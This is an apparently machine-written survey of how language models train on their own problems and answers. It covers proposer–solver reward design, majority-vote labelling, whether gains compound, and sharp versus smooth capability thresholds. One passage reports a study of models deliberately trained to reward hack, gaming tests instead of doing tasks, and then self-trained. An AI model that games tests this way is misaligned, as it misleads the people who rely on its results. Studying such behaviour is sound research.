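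In Hex, the search improved again each time the apprentice caught up with it. An apprentice trained on plain search played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games. A search guided by this apprentice then beat the plain search in 97% of games, whereas a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The final version won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many.

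Search is harder for a language model, because a half-written answer can continue in an enormous number of ways and there are usually no rules for scoring the finished text. The nearest equivalent is to sample many answers and choose among them with a test or a vote.

### How hard a practice problem should be

A model that practises mathematics has no opponent at its own level, but it can write its own problems. Usually a proposer writes the problems and a solver attempts them, with both starting as the same base model. The proposer has to write problems that make sense, their difficulty has to suit the solver, and there has to be a way to determine the right answers.

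The effect of difficulty follows from a short calculation. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is the success rate p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average squared reward is also p. Therefore

variance = average squared reward − (average reward)² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

If a model solves a problem with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, to about 0.01 at 1%, and to zero at 0% or 100%. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same problem, so it gets no signal from problems the model always or never solves.

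Three groups that published proposer–solver systems in 2025 turned this idea into different rewards for the proposer. (They are not the Chen, Zhao and Huang groups mentioned in earlier sections.)

- Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave a reward of 1 to any problem that was neither too easy nor too hard.
- Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave 1 − p if the solver succeeded at least once, and nothing if it always or never succeeded.
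- Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, gave 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, which is highest at 50%.

| Solver's success rate | Variance | Self-Questioning | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Huang and colleagues justify their choice with a formula from earlier work, in which the distance between the current solver and an ideally trained one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the success rate and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. But if the ideal solver is the one in He and colleagues' formula for full optimisation, this is an approximation for large β, not a strict minimum, and with β at 0.1 the distance is greatest at a success rate of about 10%. The solver then has most to gain from problems it seldom solves, which is the premise of Absolute Zero's reward, although it also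 needs more attempts to find a success. The argument for aiming at exactly 50% is therefore weaker than the argument for avoiding problems the solver always or never solves.

### Where the answers come from

Absolute Zero gets its answers from a code executor, a program that runs other programs. The proposer writes a short Python function and an input, and the executor runs the function on that input to get the output. It rejects functions that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice. The solver then has to predict the output from the function and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a function that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The answers are as reliable as the result of a chess game. The only problem people supplied was a seed function that returns its input unchanged.

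R-Zero has no executor, so the solver answers each mathematics problem ten times and the majority answer becomes the label. The system keeps a problem for training only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the majority. The "success rate" in its reward is therefore the rate at which the solver's answers agree. A question with two equally natural readings would split the answers in half and earn the proposer the maximum reward.

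Self-Questioning Language Models uses both approaches. In arithmetic and algebra, it takes a vote among the solver's answers. In programming, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem, and the solver's reward comes from running its code on those tests. The only human input is a prompt that names the topic and format.

One of the system's examples shows how a vote can select a wrong answer. After 20 steps, the proposer had progressed from 563 + 247 − 189 to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The division gives about 3.69, but the solver rounded it down to 3 and answered 235. If most attempts round down too, the vote selects 235 and training rewards the mistake.

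### Gains at different sizes

The scores below are averages over mathematics and programming tests for Absolute Zero, and over mathematics tests alone for R-Zero.

| System | Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
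| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.9 | 7.4 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 53.7 | 5.1 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 38.5 | 2.1 |

Larger models gained more from Absolute Zero but slightly less from R-Zero, so there is no general rule about how size affects the gain. The starting score doesn't predict the gain either, since the 7B and 14B coding models started with the same score and the 14B model gained three points more.

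Skill in the kind of problem used for practice may matter more. Zhao and colleagues compared the 7B coding model with the general model of the same size. The coding model began behind in mathematics, at 23.9% against 27.5%, but after practising only on code it finished slightly ahead, at 39.1% against 38.4%.

Huang and colleagues also trained their four base models with Absolute Zero, which raised the mathematics averages by 3.9, 4.0, 0.6 and 0.2 points. R-Zero produced larger gains for all four models, but it trained them on mathematics while Absolute Zero used code, so the comparison doesn't show that voting is a better source of answers than an executor.

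Self-Questioning Language Models raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A coding version of the model went from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. But when Chen and colleagues rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format, it still reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations. About 11 of the 16 points gained on equations therefore required no information about which answers were right. On the programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained about 15 points and a 3-billion-parameter one about three. All these figures are the best scores reached within 100 steps, so they would not show a later decline.

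### What goes wrong in long runs

Models trained with R-Zero improved at first and then got worse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first iteration, at step 15. A model with 4 billion parameters improved for three iterations, but its performance dropped sharply in the fourth.

The proposer's problems got harder, as intended. A fixed version of the solver scored 59% on the first iteration's problems and 47% on the third's. But the labels chosen by vote became less accurate as the problems got harder. Taking GPT-4o's answers as correct, Huang and colleagues found that 79% of the labels were right in the first iteration and 63% in the third. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem, because the rules of the game determine the result as accurately in a difficult game as in an easy one.

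Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. In a second check, which used Google's Gemini to supply the correct answers, the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still at its peak with 48.8% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases. Using separate copies of the model for the two roles helped. When one set of parameters did both, performance peaked after one iteration and the labels were less accurate from the start.

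Absolute Zero gets exact answers from an executor, but its smallest model also stopped improving on its own types of task after about 200 steps, while the two larger models kept improving. This plateau was milder than R-Zero's decline, but the models and tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the executor.

Later systems use other sources of feedback. *Dr. Zero* (2026) has a proposer write questions that require several searches, and uses an external search environment to train both the proposer and the solver. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the proposer and solver, so the method can extend to tasks without checkable answers. This brings back the risk that the judge and solver make the same mistakes.

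### Stepping stones towards a problem the model can't solve

The systems above choose problems to suit the solver. A developer may instead have specific problems the model never solves and need easier problems that lead up to them.

AlphaProof set itself problems in formal mathematics, where a program can check each proof line by line. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) describes how, for problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the system generated variations of a problem and trained on the proofs it found for them until it could prove the original. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems. The proof checker has the same role as the rules of a game, so a wrong proof of a variation never earns a reward. Nature Asia's 2025 announcement of the research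 article on AlphaProof notes that the system still had limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

*Asking the Right Questions* (2026) looked at what makes a good stepping stone. For each of 100 competition problems, the researchers read the self-written problem that had helped the solver most, and sorted them into five types. Suppose that the target is to count the ways to cover a 2 × 50 strip with dominoes. The five types would then look roughly like this:

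- Reduce the scale, by using a 2 × 5 strip.
- Simplify the constraints, by fixing the position of the first domino.
- Generalise, by asking for a formula for a strip of length n.
- Solve an intermediate step, such as how the count for one length depends on shorter lengths.
- Practise the method on a different question, such as counting the ways to climb stairs one or two at a time.

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tested whether a model can write useful practice problems without seeing the hard problems they are meant to prepare for. They collected mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts and made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes 64 problems with answers. The student trains on them for ten steps and then attempts a sample of the hard problems. The teacher learns what to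 write only from its reward, which is the student's improvement on that sample.

A model trained directly on hard MATH problems solved 9.6% of held-out hard ones within 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's best problems raised this by 9.3 points, while making four times as many attempts during direct training raised it by 2.8. On a second set of competition problems, the teacher's problems added 4.2 points. They provided 75% of the benefit of thousands of ordinary MATH problems on the first set and 50% on the second.

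A stronger model acting as judge rated 63% of the teacher's problems well-posed but only 32.8% of its solutions fully correct. In one problem, the teacher asked for the value of x in an equation that also contained an unknown y, and gave the answer as 3. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure of a question matters more than the correctness of its answer. A less surprising possibility is that the student learns from the third of the problems with correct answers. If it seldom produces the same wrong answer as the teacher, it is rarely rewarded on the others.

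When the researchers rewarded the teacher for problems of moderate difficulty instead of measured progress, more of its answers were correct (55%), but its problems were much more alike and helped less. One of three teachers trained this way produced little or no progress on the hard problems.

### Is writing a useful problem easier than solving a hard one?

Sundaram and colleagues give the most direct evidence that the base model can already write useful problems. After training, their teacher could write problems that helped with the hard set, yet it was no better at solving that set than the base model. Some students also made progress with problems from an untrained teacher. Training therefore mainly made an existing ability more reliable.

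The other systems also suggest that writing usable problems takes little special skill. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the result was just 1.4 points lower. In Self-Questioning Language Models, scores were one to five points lower when the proposer was never trained. In R-Zero, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points with an untrained proposer, compared with 5.1 with a trained one, but the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 2.4 compared with 7.4. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote problems good enough for one iteration of improvement.

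A problem is useful for training only if there is some way to reward the solver, so being able to write problems, the easier skill, isn't enough. Absolute Zero needs a code executor to check answers. Sundaram and colleagues' teacher needs the true answers to the hard training problems to measure the student's progress. R-Zero uses neither and instead relies on the solver's majority answers, which become less accurate as the problems get harder.

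Some of the hard problems in the stepping-stone experiment also had a true success rate above zero, since the base model solved a few of them when the researchers sampled from it again. The same may be true of the tasks in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned from its own written reviews of failed attempts. The model trained separately on two software repairs that it had failed 64 times out of 64, and reached success rates of 1.75% and 3.29%. A model that already had those success rates would fail 64 times in a row about 32% and 12% of the time, so the results are weak evidence that the model went from no ability to some.

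Recent work tries to remove the need for known correct answers. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (November 2026) shows the model a hard problem and asks for three strictly easier ones, each with exactly one answer. The model solves these, then reads the worked solutions before attempting the original. It has to recognise what would make the problem easier, whereas the teacher in Sundaram and colleagues' experiment could discover this by trial and error.

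Easier problems help partly because a model labels them more accurately. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model, with its own verdicts as labels, on knights-and-knaves puzzles with two or three people and then on ones with four or five. It reached 44.8%, compared with 41.2% when the puzzles came in mixed order. But the easy-first order also helped when the labels were true, so more accurate labels can't be the only reason.

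## Whether the gains compound or run out

When a base model is good enough and its verifier favours correct answers, the first round of training usually brings a gain. After that, gains may stop, they may shrink, or each round may make the next more productive. Dividing each round's gain by the previous round's is a simple way to tell these outcomes apart. The scores below are invented, and the test has no maximum score.

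| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gain | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Shrinking gains | 40 | 50 | 55 | 57.5 | 0.5 |
| Growing gains | 40 | 50 | 65 | 87.5 | 1.5 |

If the ratio r stays constant below 1, all the gains together add up to

total gain = first gain / (1 − r)

In the second row that is 20 points, so the score never passes 60. If the ratio stays at 1 or above, there is no such limit.

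Most benchmarks have a maximum score, and this distorts the ratio. Suppose a model starts with even odds of a correct answer, and three rounds of training multiply those odds by three, four and five. The improvement is speeding up, but accuracy goes from 50% to 75%, 92% and 98%, so the gains seem to shrink. With weak models, the distortion makes the gains seem to grow. One verifier described earlier multiplies the odds by 1.4 in every round. Starting from 10%, accuracy rises by 3.5 points, then 4.4, then 5.5, and the gains keep growing until about half the answers are correct, although the verifier never improves. A fair test has to use either the odds or a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the longest sum a model can do.

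### A target set by the base model

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. A model that trains only on its own output and its own judgements therefore can't learn a fact it doesn't already contain. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that such a model can still improve because it contains knowledge it has trouble expressing, and training makes that knowledge easier to reach.

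A model might begin its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces one of the 6% answers and misses the 36% one. Finding the most likely answer can be intractable when answers are long, but calculating the probability of any given answer is easy. The model can therefore sample many answers, keep the one with the highest probability, and train on it.

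This is sharpening in a narrower sense than the one used so far, since it shifts the model towards answers to which it assigns higher probability. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks. Picking the most probable of 50 samples often scored higher than choosing the most likely token at each step, and training some of the models on answers picked this way also raised their scores.

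The number of samples needed depends on κ, which in Fu and colleagues' theory is higher when the base model gives its most likely answer a lower probability. If that probability is 36%, the answer turns up about once in three samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities, the total number of samples and lookups must in the worst case grow roughly in proportion to κ. A method designed to explore unusual answers can sometimes avoid this growth.

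The base model's most likely answer to each question, right or wrong, is fixed before training starts. Once that answer has a probability above 50%, choosing the most likely token at each step always produces it, because each of its tokens then has a probability above 50% given the tokens before it. After that, sharpening has little to add. It can produce a single gain or a series of shrinking gains, but there is no reason to expect it to produce growing ones.

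### Progress that slows as the gap closes

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe the whole course of a self-training loop with two equations. They measure a model's uncertainty about a response by how low a probability the model assigns to it. Solver uncertainty, S, is the average for single responses. Verifier uncertainty, V, is the average for the best of several responses, chosen after the model has discarded those it scores poorly. The solver-verifier gap is G = S − V.

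They assume that training lowers both quantities at a speed that depends on the gap. With the minor constants left out,

dS/dt = −α × G and dV/dt = −β × G

where t counts passes through the training questions, and α and β are the rates at which the solver and the verifier improve. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

dG/dt = −(α − β) × G

so the gap shrinks exponentially if α is larger than β. Each pass then brings a fixed fraction of the previous pass's gain, and the solver's total improvement is

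total fall in S = starting gap × α / (α − β)

If the verifier doesn't improve, β is zero and the solver ends up where the verifier started. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver's total improvement is twice the starting gap between them. If the verifier improved faster than the solver, the gap would widen and the gains would grow. Sun and colleagues rule this out by assuming that α is larger than β, so they don't prove that progress will slow down.

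Their measurements fit the assumption. Over ten passes through two sets of mathematics problems, exponential curves matched the uncertainties of Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). Its accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on the harder set and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. For a model with 1 billion parameters, they estimated a decay rate of 0.244, which means each pass gained about 78% as much as the one before. A version of that model already trained with reinforcement learning improved at about a ninth of the rate, presumably because it had little gap left to close.

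Ten passes are too few to tell an exponential curve from other curves that flatten out, and uncertainty also falls when a model becomes sure of a wrong answer. Still, the pattern agrees with the results of Song and colleagues, in which the gap closed within two or three rounds.

Sun and colleagues also tried to raise the limit by adding a fixed number of answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On the harder problems, this raised Phi-4-mini's score by 1.2 points and that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 3.4. On GSM8K, Phi-4-mini did not improve and the Llama model's score fell by 0.8 points. Both models had already reached almost 89% on GSM8K without DeepSeek-V3's answers, and DeepSeek-V3 itself scores only 91.2%, so its answers could add little there.

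### More reliable, or able to solve more?

Whether a self-training loop's gains grow or shrink is a separate question from whether it teaches the model to solve new kinds of problem or only makes it more reliable on old ones. Strozzi (2026) tested both in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. The model had to work out a text transformation, such as turning full names into initials, from two examples and write a short program for it. An interpreter then checked the program by running it on further examples, which ruled out verification errors on those examples and required no stronger model.

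Strozzi trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct programs for two rounds, in four independent runs. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts worked. The average gain shrank from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

The ratios are about 0.26 and 0.55, but two rounds give only one ratio per run. The second gain on the easier tasks varied so much between runs that it can't be distinguished from zero. Strozzi writes that every run slowed down, but in the run reported in most detail, the number of harder tasks solved rose from 76 to 84 to 92 out of 200, a gain of eight each round. Slowing is clear on the easier tasks but less certain on the harder ones.

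The comparison at larger sampling budgets is firmer.

| | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model led with eight attempts, but the base model led with 64 in all four runs. Training had made some solutions more common and others so rare that they no longer appeared in 64 attempts.

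Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had already found this crossover in reinforcement learning with perfect or nearly perfect verifiers. They compared base models with their trained successors in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its successor within 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

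Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while making it less likely to solve some problems over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, but the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the second. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in their key-and-hammer game, where training on the usual solution made the rare one rarer.

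Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late successes, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The crossover also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is very hard.

### Does longer training add abilities?

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do, but they leave open whether much more training would change this. When they raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still eventually scored higher.

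The best-known reply, which Strozzi discusses, is ProRL, by a different Liu and colleagues. They trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks and periodically reset the reference model that limits drift. They reported higher pass@k at every k tested, including on problems the base model had never solved. Strozzi objects that a score of zero can result from too few samples. In the text-transformation tasks, every problem type whose score rose from zero had at most five test examples.

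Sun and colleagues interpret the sudden rise in their robot-puzzle experiment as the model discovering a new procedure. They saw the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model from another family and in programs that simulate bouncing balls. But the model may already have been succeeding very occasionally before the rise. Each rise is also a single large gain on one type of problem, and in at least one run, continued training ended in collapse.

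A third reply depends on outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a teacher model wrote solutions in each of three rounds to 20 problems that the model in training rarely or never solved. After reinforcement learning, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's 60 solutions were apparently enough to raise the limit on what the model could solve.

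### Apparent gains in a model that never trained

Claims about newly solved problems are easy to get wrong because they depend on very rare successes. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such claims would arise by chance. They gave an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same tests as their trained models, with 128 attempts per problem. The copy failed every attempt at 25 competition problems in the first test, then solved seven of them in the second. By the usual definition, this was a 28% expansion of its abilities.

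Chance explains this. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, it fails 128 times in a row about 53% of the time. Even after such a run, it has a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128 attempts. Requiring two successes instead of one seemed to remove the false gains, but the false gains came back when Xu and colleagues compared more pairs of tests on the untrained model.

They pooled 11 tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each trained model did better. They then looked at the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times.

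| Training data for three rounds | Change in overall accuracy | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, chosen by majority vote (three runs) | −1.5 to +3.3 points | 0 to 2 |
| Own answers, chosen by answer key (one run) | +1.8 points | 2 |
| Answers from a stronger model (three runs) | +13.0 to +15.8 points | 8 to 11 |

Learning from a stronger model helped with rarely solved problems far more than self-training did, which supports Yue and colleagues. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the numbers were too small to show a difference. Xu and colleagues also limit their conclusion to short runs like theirs, which took about 270 training steps and updated only a small set of added parameters.

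Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, training on answers selected using the answer key raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but 106 problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved. Chance alone would produce about eight such losses. The researchers had picked these problems to make losses easy to see, so the rate on ordinary problems is probably lower.

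The same noise affects the ratio of gains. If a score can move by two points without any training, a gain of two points followed by one of three is no evidence that the gains are growing.

### Longer sums, one digit at a time

The best evidence that the gains can continue comes from arithmetic. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer with only 14 million parameters that first learned addition from 2 million correct examples with up to 16 digits. It then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process with 18 digits, then 19, and so on. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, without any further correct answers from outside.

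These sums had their digits in reverse order, so 47 + 38 becomes 74 + 83, and the model writes 5 (from 7 + 8, carrying 1) and then 8 (from 4 + 3 + 1). Each step is easy because each new digit depends on only two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. A 17-digit sum just adds one more step to the familiar procedure, so a model that has learned the procedure will usually get it right. In the normal order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the far end, so longer sums are harder in a way that training on shorter ones doesn't prepare the model for.

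In their summary, Lee and colleagues mention going from 10 digits to 100, but the run that reached 100 started at 16 and used reversed digits. With digits in the normal order, the model went from 10 to about 75, and only with a filter. Without the filter, its answers got worse within ten rounds, which the researchers call an error avalanche. Training on wrong answers to 11-digit sums made the model worse at 12-digit sums, training on those answers made it worse at 13-digit sums, and so on. If each round kept only 99% of the previous round's accuracy, 84 rounds would leave 43% of the original accuracy.

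Several things kept errors from building up:

- The original correct examples stayed in the training data, along with everything from earlier rounds.
- Each round raised the difficulty only slightly, so most of the new answers were right.
- A filter removed answers much shorter than the longest in the batch, because the model's usual mistake was to leave out digits or steps.
- For multiplication, the researchers trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On five-digit by six-digit problems, this raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 93.3%.

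The last filter is a vote among models that make different mistakes, whereas the votes in test-time reinforcement learning all come from one model. With this vote and the length filter, models trained on five-digit multiplication learned to multiply nine-digit numbers. A vote among three models also extended maze solving from paths of nine steps to paths of 30.

Lee and colleagues also added deliberate errors to the training data and found that the model tolerated more of them after 20 rounds than after five. It still repeated many of the wrong answers it had trained on, but these did not stop it from applying the right procedure to new sums.

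When each round adds one digit, the ratio of each gain to the last is 1 by design. But the model's reach beyond its training data grew roughly in line with the number of rounds, so later rounds could take larger steps. If a model can always manage sums a tenth longer than those it has trained on, its limit goes from 20 digits to 22, 24.2 and 26.6, and each gain is 1.1 times the last. When the researchers let the steps grow in this way, the model improved faster at copying and reversed addition, and it reached ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters sped up more than the small transformer.

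The gains here do compound, on a difficulty scale with no upper limit. But for the faster schedule, the researchers chose the next lengths by checking the model's accuracy against true answers, which would not be available for problems nobody had solved. The tasks are also unusual in having an exact measure of difficulty and a single procedure that works at every level. When the model had to multiply without writing out the steps, it couldn't solve slightly longer problems, so it couldn't produce useful training data for the next round.

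### Feedback, coverage and capacity

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what would let a model keep improving in a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it has started. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that such a model could master any ability if three conditions hold:

- Feedback must be informative and must keep matching what people outside the system actually want. Training can correct a model's behaviour, but it can't correct the feedback itself.
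- Coverage must stay broad, so that the model keeps producing varied data about everything that matters. A perfect judge is no help if the model never produces the good answer for it to approve.
- Capacity, meaning memory and computing power, must be sufficient. Schaul treats this as a temporary obstacle, on the assumption that computing power keeps growing.

The paper contains no experiments and argues for the three conditions only informally, but the conditions help explain the results above. Strozzi's loop had exact feedback, but its coverage narrowed. Under majority voting, accuracy rises and then falls because the feedback fails as the model learns to agree with itself. In Lee and colleagues' loop, the researchers supplied the coverage by writing longer sums, and the filters kept the feedback accurate enough, so even their model was not in a closed system.

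Schaul's example is a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved at the time. A program provides feedback by checking each proof, and the model provides coverage by adding its own intermediate results to a growing list of things to prove. For subjects without a checker, Schaul proposes having the model play many narrow language games, such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A good rule for one narrow game is easier to write than a single rule for everything, but the system still needs a way to choose which games are worth playing.

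There is little public evidence on whether any frontier model improves in a sustained loop of this kind. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* covers 1,250 papers, nearly all of which describe improvement against a fixed standard, with people checking the results. It notes that outsiders know only what the leading laboratories choose to publish. In an essay it describes, the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while people still chose the research problems. Having Claude write code could speed up the development of the next model, but it is different from training a model on its own answers.

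## Whether the threshold is sharp and can be foreseen in smaller models

People often imagine a single level of capability below which a self-training loop makes a model worse and above which it makes the model better. If the change at that level were abrupt, a loop that had failed in every small model could start to work in a slightly larger one. The argument for such a level has three steps:

1. Training lowers accuracy when selection favours wrong answers and raises it when selection favours correct ones.
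2. More capable models select better.
3. So some level of capability separates the loops that degrade a model from those that improve it.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Rad and colleagues' programming experiment supports the first step, since accuracy fell almost to zero when J was slightly negative and rose when J was positive. But a model trained on its own outputs can change even when no score or judge selects them. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to misbehave in known ways, such as reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task. They then trained the models further on their own outputs. When they used one output per prompt, with no score or judge, reward hacking fell in 70% of 20 runs. They generated each output by taking the most probable token at every step, which is itself a mild form of selection.

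The second step is only partly true. Song and colleagues found that larger models were better judges but made mistakes that were harder to spot. J could therefore rise, level off or fall as a model improves, and a loop could change from harmful to helpful more than once.

Even if both premises hold, they show only that the effect of training changes sign somewhere. They don't show that it changes suddenly. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this point about a larger loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In this model,

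R = χ × a / σ

where a is how much a gain in capability raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and when R is below 1, it fades. Near the boundary, it grows at a rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

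where v is the speed of progress and τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. If vσ is 1 per year and τ is half a year, an extra gain fades by about 3% a year when R is 0.95 and grows by about 3% a year when R is 1.05. At that rate it would take 21 years to double, so nobody would notice the crossing when it happened. Burtsev adds that R can pass 1 at any level of capability, because it depends on the whole development process.

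### A hundred sharp flips can make a smooth curve

The effect of training on a single question can switch abruptly from helping to hurting. Under majority voting, this happens when a wrong answer becomes more common than the correct one. But a test contains many questions, and they may switch at different levels of model capability.

Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100 and each of 100 questions has its own flip level. The loop raises a model's success rate on a question by 10 points if the model's capability is at or above that level, and lowers it by 10 points otherwise. The table shows the average change for three models.

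| Where the questions flip | Capability 30 | Capability 50 | Capability 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each level from 1 to 100 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Ten at each level from 46 to 55 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| All at level 60 | −10 | −10 | +10 |

In the first row, the weakest model gains on 30 questions and loses on 70, for an average change of −4 points. Each extra level of capability adds 0.2 points, with no jump at level 50, where gains and losses balance. The balance point also depends on the choice of questions, so if a developer dropped the 40 hardest, the model at level 30 would break even.

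Real training runs can contain such a mixture. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles with known solutions. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had almost never produced, and sometimes that of a wrong move.

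The average changes abruptly when all the questions depend on one missing skill, as in the last row. The skill can be trivial. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the top of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values and retrained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero because the model could not answer in the required format. With more than 20%, every run scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. (This group is separate from the Zhao groups behind Absolute Zero and *Self-Distilled Reasoner*.)

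The questions can also affect one another during training. In Ye and colleagues' majority-vote training, for example, the answer "1" became dominant across questions. When questions interact this way, the training loop can fail abruptly even if they start with very different flip levels.

### Does all-or-nothing scoring create the jump?

The wider debate about sudden abilities in language models offers another reason for doubt. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If an answer has L tokens, each is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, then

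chance of a fully correct answer = pᴸ

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |

As models grow, the number of wrong tokens in their answers falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, where accuracy seemed to jump at the largest size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Of the sudden abilities that other researchers had reported on a large benchmark, more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

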